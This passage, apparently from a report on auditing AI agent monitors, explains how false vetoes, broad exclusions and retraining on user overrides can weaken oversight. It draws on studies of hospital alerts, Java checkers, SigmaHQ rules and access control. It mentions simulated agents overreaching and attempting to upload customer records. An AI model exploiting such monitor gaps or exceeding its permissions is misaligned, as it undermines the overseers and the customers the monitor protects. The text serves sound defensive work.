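Doctors who override an alert can often type a reason. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student reading these reasons noticed that some were angry. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then tested whether they could use such comments to identify faulty rules. They took the 120 rules that had received at least ten comments in nearly two years and read up to 50 comments for each. One researcher checked the comments against patients' records and each rule's logic, and another reviewed the findings.

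They classed 62 of the rules as broken because an alert had fired at least once when the stated rule didn't call for it. Another 13 worked as stated but didn't account for something important in the patient's record. The comments therefore revealed faults in 75 rules, more than a quarter of the 282 in use.

One broken rule warned of low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. A doctor objected that the patient's potassium was 4.3, well above the limit of 3.0. The alert fired whenever the potassium field held a word, such as "hemolyzed" (a damaged blood sample), instead of a number. After the hospital fixed the rule, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

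Another rule recommended blood tests for patients on the immunosuppressant cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops and didn't need the test. The software had followed the rule, which didn't consider how the patient took the drug. This is closer to an error in a written policy, whereas the digoxin alert resembles a monitor's mistake. By that comparison, the comments revealed far more mistakes in applying rules than faults in the rules themselves. But Aaron and colleagues put a rule with both problems in the "broken" group, so 13 is the minimum number of rules that were themselves faulty.

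They also tested three ways of ranking the 120 rules so that the faulty ones came first.

| Ranking | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 12 or 13 |
| How often doctors commented | 8 |
| Share of comments with words or punctuation that suggested frustration | 16 |
| Share of comments that a trained text classifier flagged | 17 |

How often people commented was no help, but what they wrote was. The simple word list did almost as well as the trained classifier.

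This method depends on people writing useful comments. In the Saudi hospitals described earlier, Alsaidan and colleagues found that doctors typed a reason for fewer than one override in 200. With a coding agent, the user's next message ("that's our own server") could serve as a comment, but no user is there to object when the agent runs overnight.

### Rules for Java programs

Programs that check other programs provide a cleaner test. They apply their rules mechanically, so a false alarm is usually the fault of the rule. *How Good are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) tested 182 rules for using the standard library of the Java programming language. Other researchers had written the rules from the library's documentation. The checker monitored 200 open-source projects while their tests ran and reported each violation.

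*How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, by Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, extends the study and gives results for each rule. The researchers inspected 652 violations and found 110 real bugs and 530 false alarms, with 12 too hard to judge. False alarms made up 83% of the violations they could judge, and about 86% in a repeat with 18 larger projects. The real bugs were often valuable to find, since developers accepted 76 of the 95 that the team reported.

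Grouping the violations by rule saved the researchers a great deal of work. They read the rules and set aside 21 that were broken, couldn't reveal a real bug or always raised false alarms. Those 21 had produced about 90% of the violations in the projects' own tests, and each reviewer needed between 4 and 54 minutes to inspect a single violation.

The rules that remained varied enormously.

| Rule, in simplified form | Real bugs | False alarms |
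|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a collection has another item before taking one | 4 | 150 |
| Finish writing buffered data before reading the result | 55 | 68 |
| Lock a shared collection before going through it | 19 | 3 |

The rule about taking an item from a collection recognised only one way of checking that an item was there, so a program that safely checked the collection's size instead still broke the rule. The buffered-data rule overlooked one valid way to finish writing. In one false alarm, the checker correctly detected a violation of a rule that was itself wrong.

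The buffered-data rule also found half of the 110 bugs, though 37 of its 55 were in one project. A team that deleted the rule because most of its alarms were false would have missed all 55, so adding the missing exception would be better.

Auditors can't use the 83% figure to predict how many of an agent monitor's vetoes are false. A language model can use common sense where a rule leaves something out, but it also makes mistakes that a mechanical checker wouldn't.

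### From a cluster of vetoes to a new wording

In the invented month described earlier, a monitor made 800 vetoes under its data exfiltration rule, and reviewers judged 45 of a random 100 to be false. Suppose they now sort those 100 vetoes by destination.

| Destination | Vetoes in the sample | False |
|---|---|---|
| builds.example.net | 38 | 36 |
| Public file-sharing sites | 27 | 2 |
| Partner companies' servers | 15 | 6 |
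| Others | 20 | 1 |

The rule is "Block uploads of company data to outside services." Three colleagues who don't work on builds read the rule and the monitor's input, and all three would block the uploads to builds.example.net. They then find that address on the company's list of rented servers and change their minds about the 36 uploads. The policy omits the fact that the company rents this server.

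The obvious fix is to trust the server completely. But two of the 38 vetoes were right, because the agent was about to upload customer records, and complete trust would let those uploads through. The team drafts something narrower:

> The company rents the server builds.example.net. Allow uploads of compiled programs and test reports to it. Block all other uploads of company data to it, including passwords and customer records. Block uploads of company data to outside services.

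Claude Code has a command that asks a model to review custom rules and flag any that are ambiguous, redundant or likely to cause false vetoes. That review could catch loose wording in the draft, but it couldn't have shown that the company rents the server.

To test the diagnosis, the team writes down the verdicts it expects before running anything.

| Cases | Number | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
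| New false vetoes for this server, which nobody used to write the rule | 40 | Allow |
| The right vetoes from the sample of 100 | 55 | Block |
| Seeded uploads of passwords and customer records to this server | 60 | Block |
| Seeded uploads of compiled programs to servers with similar names | 20 | Block |

The monitor judges every case ten times under the old wording and ten times under the new one, because some verdicts vary between runs even when the wording stays the same. If the monitor now allows nearly all of the 40 and still blocks the rest, the missing fact probably caused the false vetoes. If it still blocks many of the 40, the team has misdiagnosed the problem or worded the fix badly.

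Even if the monitor blocked all 60 seeded uploads in every run, that wouldn't show that the new rule is safe. By the rule of three, the monitor could still miss up to 5% of similar uploads. The team would have good reason to try the wording more widely, but not to switch everyone over at once.

Changing a policy also makes old test labels wrong. Gomes and McPeak had to relabel or rebuild their test set when they changed the kinds of behaviour their classifier should recognise. In the example of the 40 uploads, the old policy required a block and the new one doesn't. Reviewers' answers about whether a block was desirable remain valid, which is another reason to record them separately from answers about whether the policy required one.

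### A good rule and a badly behaved agent

A rule may also fire often because the agent keeps trying to do something harmful. If a team assumed that every rule that fires often is a bad rule, it could loosen the one that prevents the most harm.

The judged sample guards against this. In the example, 25 of the 27 vetoes for public file-sharing sites were right, so the rule is sound there and the team should correct the agent, for instance with an instruction in the project's CLAUDE.md file. The team can also give the same tasks to a different agent under the same rules. If most of the vetoes disappear, the first agent's habits probably caused them, though reviewers should check that the second agent isn't giving up on legitimate work.

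The number of vetoes is mainly useful for deciding where to look first. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Legunsen and colleagues concluded that Java rules with too many violations were almost always ineffective. Yet their buffered-data rule had the second-highest number of violations among the rules they inspected and found more bugs than any other.

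Overrides can increase even when neither the rule nor the people following it have changed for the worse. One of the Mayo Clinic's alerts told staff when a patient wasn't under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, but technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Interviews suggested that overrides rose because the hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at around that time, and because the alert was interrupting bedside nurses who thought infection control staff should deal with it. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert only to infection control staff, without interrupting them.

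The equivalent for an agent monitor might be a rule that worked well until the company changed its release process. The careful-reader test would show that the monitor was applying the rule correctly, but the team would have to ask the people doing the work why the rule no longer fitted.

### Harms that no rule mentions

If no rule mentions backups, as in the earlier example, a monitor that follows its rules literally will let an agent switch off a backup, and the veto log will have no entry for it. A monitor that uses its own judgement may block the action anyway. A team should collect such vetoes because each one may point to a missing rule, but the vetoes don't show how many similar actions the monitor allowed.

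A rule that never fires is also hard to interpret. In the Java study, 119 of the 182 rules had no violations, which could mean that they were useless or that the programs always obeyed them.

Comparing the rules with one another can reveal gaps that a veto log can't. Roy wanted to keep the agent from reading the contents of a protected folder and a separate protected file. After three revisions, his rules still blocked 15 commands for the folder but not for the file. The veto log couldn't show this gap because missing rules don't produce vetoes. Roy now generates the rules for both from a single inventory of what needs protection.

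Auditors can also write test cases in which two rules conflict. Zhang and colleagues, for example, generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. They looked for requests where all five OpenAI models broke the Model Spec, which may mean that no answer could satisfy it. This happened in 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and in 5.1% of those on which the five models disagreed strongly. Disagreement is therefore a useful clue to a faulty rule, although most high-disagreement requests didn't show this sign of one.

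An agent monitor would face such a case in a project where every push to the main branch immediately updates the live service. If one rule allows pushes to that branch and another blocks unapproved changes to live services, the policy doesn't specify whether the monitor should allow the push. Running the monitor on that case ten times could reveal the conflict before an agent encounters it in real work.

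## How can audit findings change the monitor without weakening it?

When auditors find that a rule causes false vetoes, the quickest fix is an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in a given circumstance. A developer whose upload the monitor blocked will complain the same day, and an administrator can add an exclusion in a minute. If that exclusion lets an agent leak a file eight months later, there is no veto to complain about, and whoever investigates the leak may never look at the exclusion. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) describes the same imbalance in access control, the settings that determine who may open which files. Users report being locked out but rarely complain of having too much access.

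A team that only responds to complaints will gradually loosen its monitor, even if each exclusion seemed reasonable when someone added it.

### Exclusions that stay for years

SigmaHQ is a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined 8,234 revisions, made over nine years, that changed the logic of these rules. They counted a revision as adding an exclusion if the rule's exceptions grew and its coverage didn't. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 ended up wider.

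The study also estimated that 96.6% of exclusions were still in force after a month, 89.9% after a year and 86.7% after three years. When contributors did remove an exclusion, they did so within its first year 76% of the time. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing, so nothing prompts anyone to reconsider. That explanation fits the data, but they didn't test it.

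Contributors apparently didn't look harder at an exclusion when no other rule covered the same attack technique. Of the 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on rules with some backup. How long exclusions lasted didn't differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain (p = 0.49), though with only 71 cases in one group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

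One rule excludes every program in a standard folder for installed software. According to a comment next to the exclusion, users should replace the folder with the specific applications they need. The exclusion has not changed in the public collection for three and a half years. Many other exclusions depend on something the monitored party can control.

An exclusion that lasts isn't necessarily wrong, since a harmless backup program may still be harmless three years later. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied public rules, not live deployments, and the organisations that use the rules may edit their own copies. The method for spotting exclusions was also imperfect. One of the researchers checked 120 revisions by hand, couldn't classify 27, and confirmed 83% of the detected additions that he could classify. Some apparent withdrawals were only spelling changes, so the real imbalance may be larger.

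Nearly a third of the additions only lengthened an existing list, so the number of rules can stay the same while the monitor blocks less and less. A team that tracks its exclusions should therefore count the entries in each list.

### Fixes that allow too much

Exclusions can also be much wider than the problem they solve. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined what administrators do when a legitimate user is denied access. They often granted too much access, typically by trying one change after another until the complaint went away. According to Shen and colleagues, the fix created a security problem in 38.1% of the cases. The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, so they may have been harder than most.

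In an example from *Multiview*, a student volunteer needs to read one year's applications, which are in a folder open only to staff. The administrator could give her access to that year's folder alone, but opening every year's folder or adding her to the staff group is easier. All three fixes end the complaint, and after either of the broader ones, the student may never notice that she can also read applications from other years.

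Uninformative error messages make such mistakes more likely. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023), 32 administrators worked on six real access problems. They made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages, such as a bare "Permission denied", and one with messages that gave more detail about the denial. *Multiview* reports a similar result for a tool that lists several possible fixes and how each would change everyone's access. The tool cut insecure fixes from 44% to 2% among 20 participants. Both groups were small and the researchers were testing their own tools, but the effects are large. A veto notice that gives only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", is much like the original messages. Whoever repairs the policy should see the full record of the veto, even if the agent doesn't.

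Generating exclusions automatically from a log of denials is riskier still. SELinux, a security system for Linux, blocks operations that its policy doesn't permit and logs each denial. A tool called *audit2allow* turns those logs into rules that allow the blocked operations. In one example from its manual, the new rule lets a program read every file with a certain label, even if the program tried to open only one. The manual warns against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" the tool recommends, and Red Hat's *Allowing Access* tells administrators to try other fixes first. The log doesn't show whether a blocked operation was legitimate, so the tool can write a rule that permits an attack as easily as one that permits ordinary work.

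Claude Code has a feature with a similar weakness. If auto mode has blocked several actions and the user hasn't described their environment, Claude Code offers to draft the description, including the servers to trust. According to Anthropic, the draft is based on the project's files and the servers named in commands that Claude recently ran. The user has to accept or discard the whole draft but can edit the saved settings afterwards. Someone should check each server in the draft, because the agent may have contacted one that it shouldn't have.

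### A procedure for changing the policy

Once a team has established that the written policy is at fault, it can change the policy in seven steps.

1. Write the narrowest exclusion that would prevent the false vetoes. Name the server, the type of file and the project.
2. Record the reason, the vetoes that prompted the exclusion, and a named owner.
3. Set an expiry date, after which the old rule returns unless someone renews the exclusion.
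4. Replay past false vetoes, past right vetoes and seeded cases under the old and new policies.
5. Run the new policy in log-only mode, where the system records its verdicts but doesn't act on them.
6. Release it to a small group first, and compare the results with a written prediction.
7. Keep the old version ready, and decide in advance what result would make the team go back to it.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend expiry or review dates for exclusions but didn't test them. Six months seems a reasonable initial term, with a warning two weeks before the date so that a lapsed exclusion doesn't stop an overnight run. Renewals also take time. If a team adds five exclusions a month and renews every one, it will have 60 after a year and ten to reconsider each month. To renew an exclusion, its owner should have to show how many actions it allowed and what a reviewer found in a random sample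 of them. Otherwise people may renew exclusions as automatically as they approve prompts.

Log-only mode is a good way to try out a stricter rule. SELinux, for example, can make a single process "permissive", so that the system logs what it would have blocked but lets the process continue. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* presents this as an alternative to making the whole system permissive. For a looser rule, log-only mode would remove the protection during the trial, so the current policy should keep blocking while the team records what the new one would have decided. Actions that only the new policy would allow stay blocked, so reviewers have to judge them without seeing an outcome.

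The replay should use the whole production system, not just the model. Gomes and McPeak tested Cursor's classifier this way, which also let them check how it inspected files and whether the system could read its answers.

### One change in numbers

In the earlier example of the rented build server, the data exfiltration rule produced about 304 vetoes a month for uploads to builds.example.net, if the sample of 100 was typical. About 288 of these were false and 16 were correct. Suppose the team reviews all 304, confirms those numbers, and replays the uploads, along with 60 seeded harmful ones, under four versions of the rule.

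| | Current rule | Trust the server completely | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False vetoes (288 harmless uploads) | 288 | 0 | 14 | 31 |
| Missed harms (16 real harmful uploads) | 0 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Missed seeded cases (60) | 0 | 60 | 3 | 0 |

The first draft uses the wording from the earlier example, which allows test reports and blocks customer records. In the replay, it still leaks some customer records because they appear in test reports. The second draft adds "Block a test report if it contains customer records." This stops the remaining leaks but causes 17 more false vetoes, mostly of reports that contain records of invented customers.

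If the team chose by total errors on the real uploads, it would pick the first draft, with 15 errors, over the second, with 31. Trusting the server completely would also look better than the second draft, with 16 errors, but all 16 would be leaks. The second draft causes 17 more retries by the agent than the first but prevents one more leak of customer records. The first draft is therefore better only if 17 retries do more harm than one leak, which is hard to imagine.

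The team wrote the second draft after seeing which seeded cases the first one missed, so they need new seeded cases to test it. If they try 300 new cases and the monitor blocks them all, the rule of three puts the miss rate for such uploads below about 1%. At 16 harmful uploads a month, that would be at most about two leaks a year, provided that the seeded cases resemble real ones.

The team must also redo the test labels, as Cursor's engineers had to. The old labels call for blocking all 304 uploads, so the second draft would appear to make 257 mistakes, all on uploads the team wanted to allow.

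The log-only trial should cover everything the monitor reviews, not just this server. Claude Code's classifier reads its rules as ordinary prose, so an exclusion for one server could affect its verdicts on others. Suppose that over two weeks the new wording would have allowed 120 blocked uploads to the build server, as expected, but also 6 to partner companies' build servers. Reviewers should read all 126, and the team should fix the wording before release if the 6 were rightly blocked.

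After release, exfiltration vetoes should fall from 800 to 543 a month, and the share that are false should fall from 45% to 19%. If vetoes fall to 400 instead, developers will be even happier, but the exclusion is probably allowing about 140 actions a month that nobody meant to allow. Unless the agents' work has changed, that would be a reason to restore the old wording before investigating, much as OpenAI restored the earlier prompt for its Codex reviewer.

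The log should record which exclusion allowed each action. If customer records later turn up on the build server, an investigator can trace the leak to the exclusion and its owner.

### A hospital that reviewed its alerts

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville followed a similar procedure for its clinical alerts in 2020. Its 419 alerts fired 488,425 times a week, and staff accepted them only 1.5% of the time. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo et al., 2022) describes the hospital's Clickbusters programme, in which 24 volunteers chose alerts to review in detail.

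Each volunteer read the alert's logic and history, looked at data on how staff responded to it, and checked the medical evidence. They discussed possible changes with the people affected. Someone then built and tested the new version outside the live system, and the team monitored it after release. The guidance was to make only one or a few changes at a time and keep the old version in case it had to be restored. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* adds that the team archived the entire process, which gives later reviewers a record of why each alert changed.

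In two rounds of about three months, the volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, turned off 10 and left 32 alone. Weekly firings fell by 71,227, or about 15%, after an adjustment for changes in alerts that nobody had modified. More than half of the reduction (40,813) came from turning off one unnecessary alert about chronic care. The other 51 changes together removed about 30,000.

McCoy and colleagues didn't report what happened to patients, so the programme may also have removed some useful warnings. One of its prizes went to the person who eliminated the most clicks, and a similar prize for eliminating vetoes would reward people for weakening the monitor. The main scoring system was better designed because it gave points for analysing an alert and evaluating the result, with more points for burdensome or complex alerts. The volunteers left 32 alerts unchanged, which suggests they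 weren't just cutting whatever they could.

The work took some volunteers as little as 2 hours and others 20 or more, and the organisers spent about 120 hours preparing. The hospital also reviews every alert at least once every two years, according to VUMC News' *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022). Regular reviews can catch an old exclusion even if nobody set an expiry date.

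### Who should approve an exclusion

The team that the monitor slows down usually knows best whether a veto was false, because it knows which servers the company rents and which branches are old. But it also benefits from every exclusion, while a leak may harm customers or another department. At Vanderbilt, the volunteers could propose changes, but the programme's sponsors or a clinical committee decided on them. This doesn't seem to have delayed changes much, since McCoy and colleagues report that most were approved quickly.

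An independent reviewer can ask who would bear the loss if the exclusion is wrong. The reviewer may also notice that two harmless-looking exclusions from different teams are dangerous together, for example if one lets agents copy customer records to a shared folder and the other lets them publish from that folder. However, independent review causes delay, and the reviewer lacks local knowledge. An overloaded reviewer may also approve everything, which adds no protection. The case for independent approval rests on incentives and examples like Vanderbilt's, not on a direct comparison with teams that approve their own exclusions.

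An August 2026 experiment gives some reason not to leave the policy entirely to users. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and 7 of them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's requests.

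The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all 7 that overreached, to the user. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Decided every action | Model decided some | Set rules first |
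|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The people who set rules blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than the first group (95% interval 8 to 32). The gap with the second group was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

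Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through only 15. A rule of "never" for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing useful, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

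The experiment was a simulation with nothing at stake, and the four categories were coarse. Yan also recruited extra people for the third group after random assignment ended, though the result was similar without them. It isn't clear why that group approved more, and developers who write exclusions for a coding agent may behave differently. Still, a team shouldn't assume that replacing a block with "ask the user" preserves most of the protection.

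A workable compromise is to let teams approve narrow exclusions for actions they can easily undo in their own projects. An exclusion for any action that is irreversible, affects other people's data or reaches outside the organisation should need approval from someone who doesn't benefit from it. The software has to enforce this division. In Claude Code, rules that should only be relaxed with independent approval belong in the stricter categories, which developers' personal exceptions can't cancel.

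### Overrides as training data

Training the monitor on users' overrides, so that it learns to allow whatever people usually approve, could save a team much of this work, but it would let tired or hurried users set the policy without knowing it. In Yan's third group, users approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. A monitor trained on those answers would learn that two-thirds of such actions were acceptable. Training on the answers of Anthropic's paid testers would be worse, because they approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

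People's approvals may not reflect their own wishes. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how the assistant should handle some of the same actions. Users in the third group were later asked about 56 overreaching actions that they had said it should never take, and they approved 24.

Retraining would also create exclusions that nobody could list. A written exclusion has an owner and an expiry date, and an administrator can delete it, but a learned one is spread through the model's weights, so the team may have to restore the whole previous model to remove it. And as the monitor blocks less, it produces fewer vetoes that could reveal the mistake.

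Overrides are safer as leads for a human reviewer. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes how researchers at Vanderbilt used staff's responses to alerts to generate suggested changes, written as readable rules, for experts to check. The changes they accepted could have eliminated 9.3% of alert firings, even though the hospital already reviewed its alerts by hand. This estimate comes from past data and doesn't show how many useful alerts the changes would have removed.

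If a team does retrain its monitor, it should train on the answers reviewers gave before they saw the monitor's verdict. The training data should include correct vetoes and missed harms as well as false vetoes. The retrained monitor should then go through the same replay, log-only trial and staged release as a new rule.
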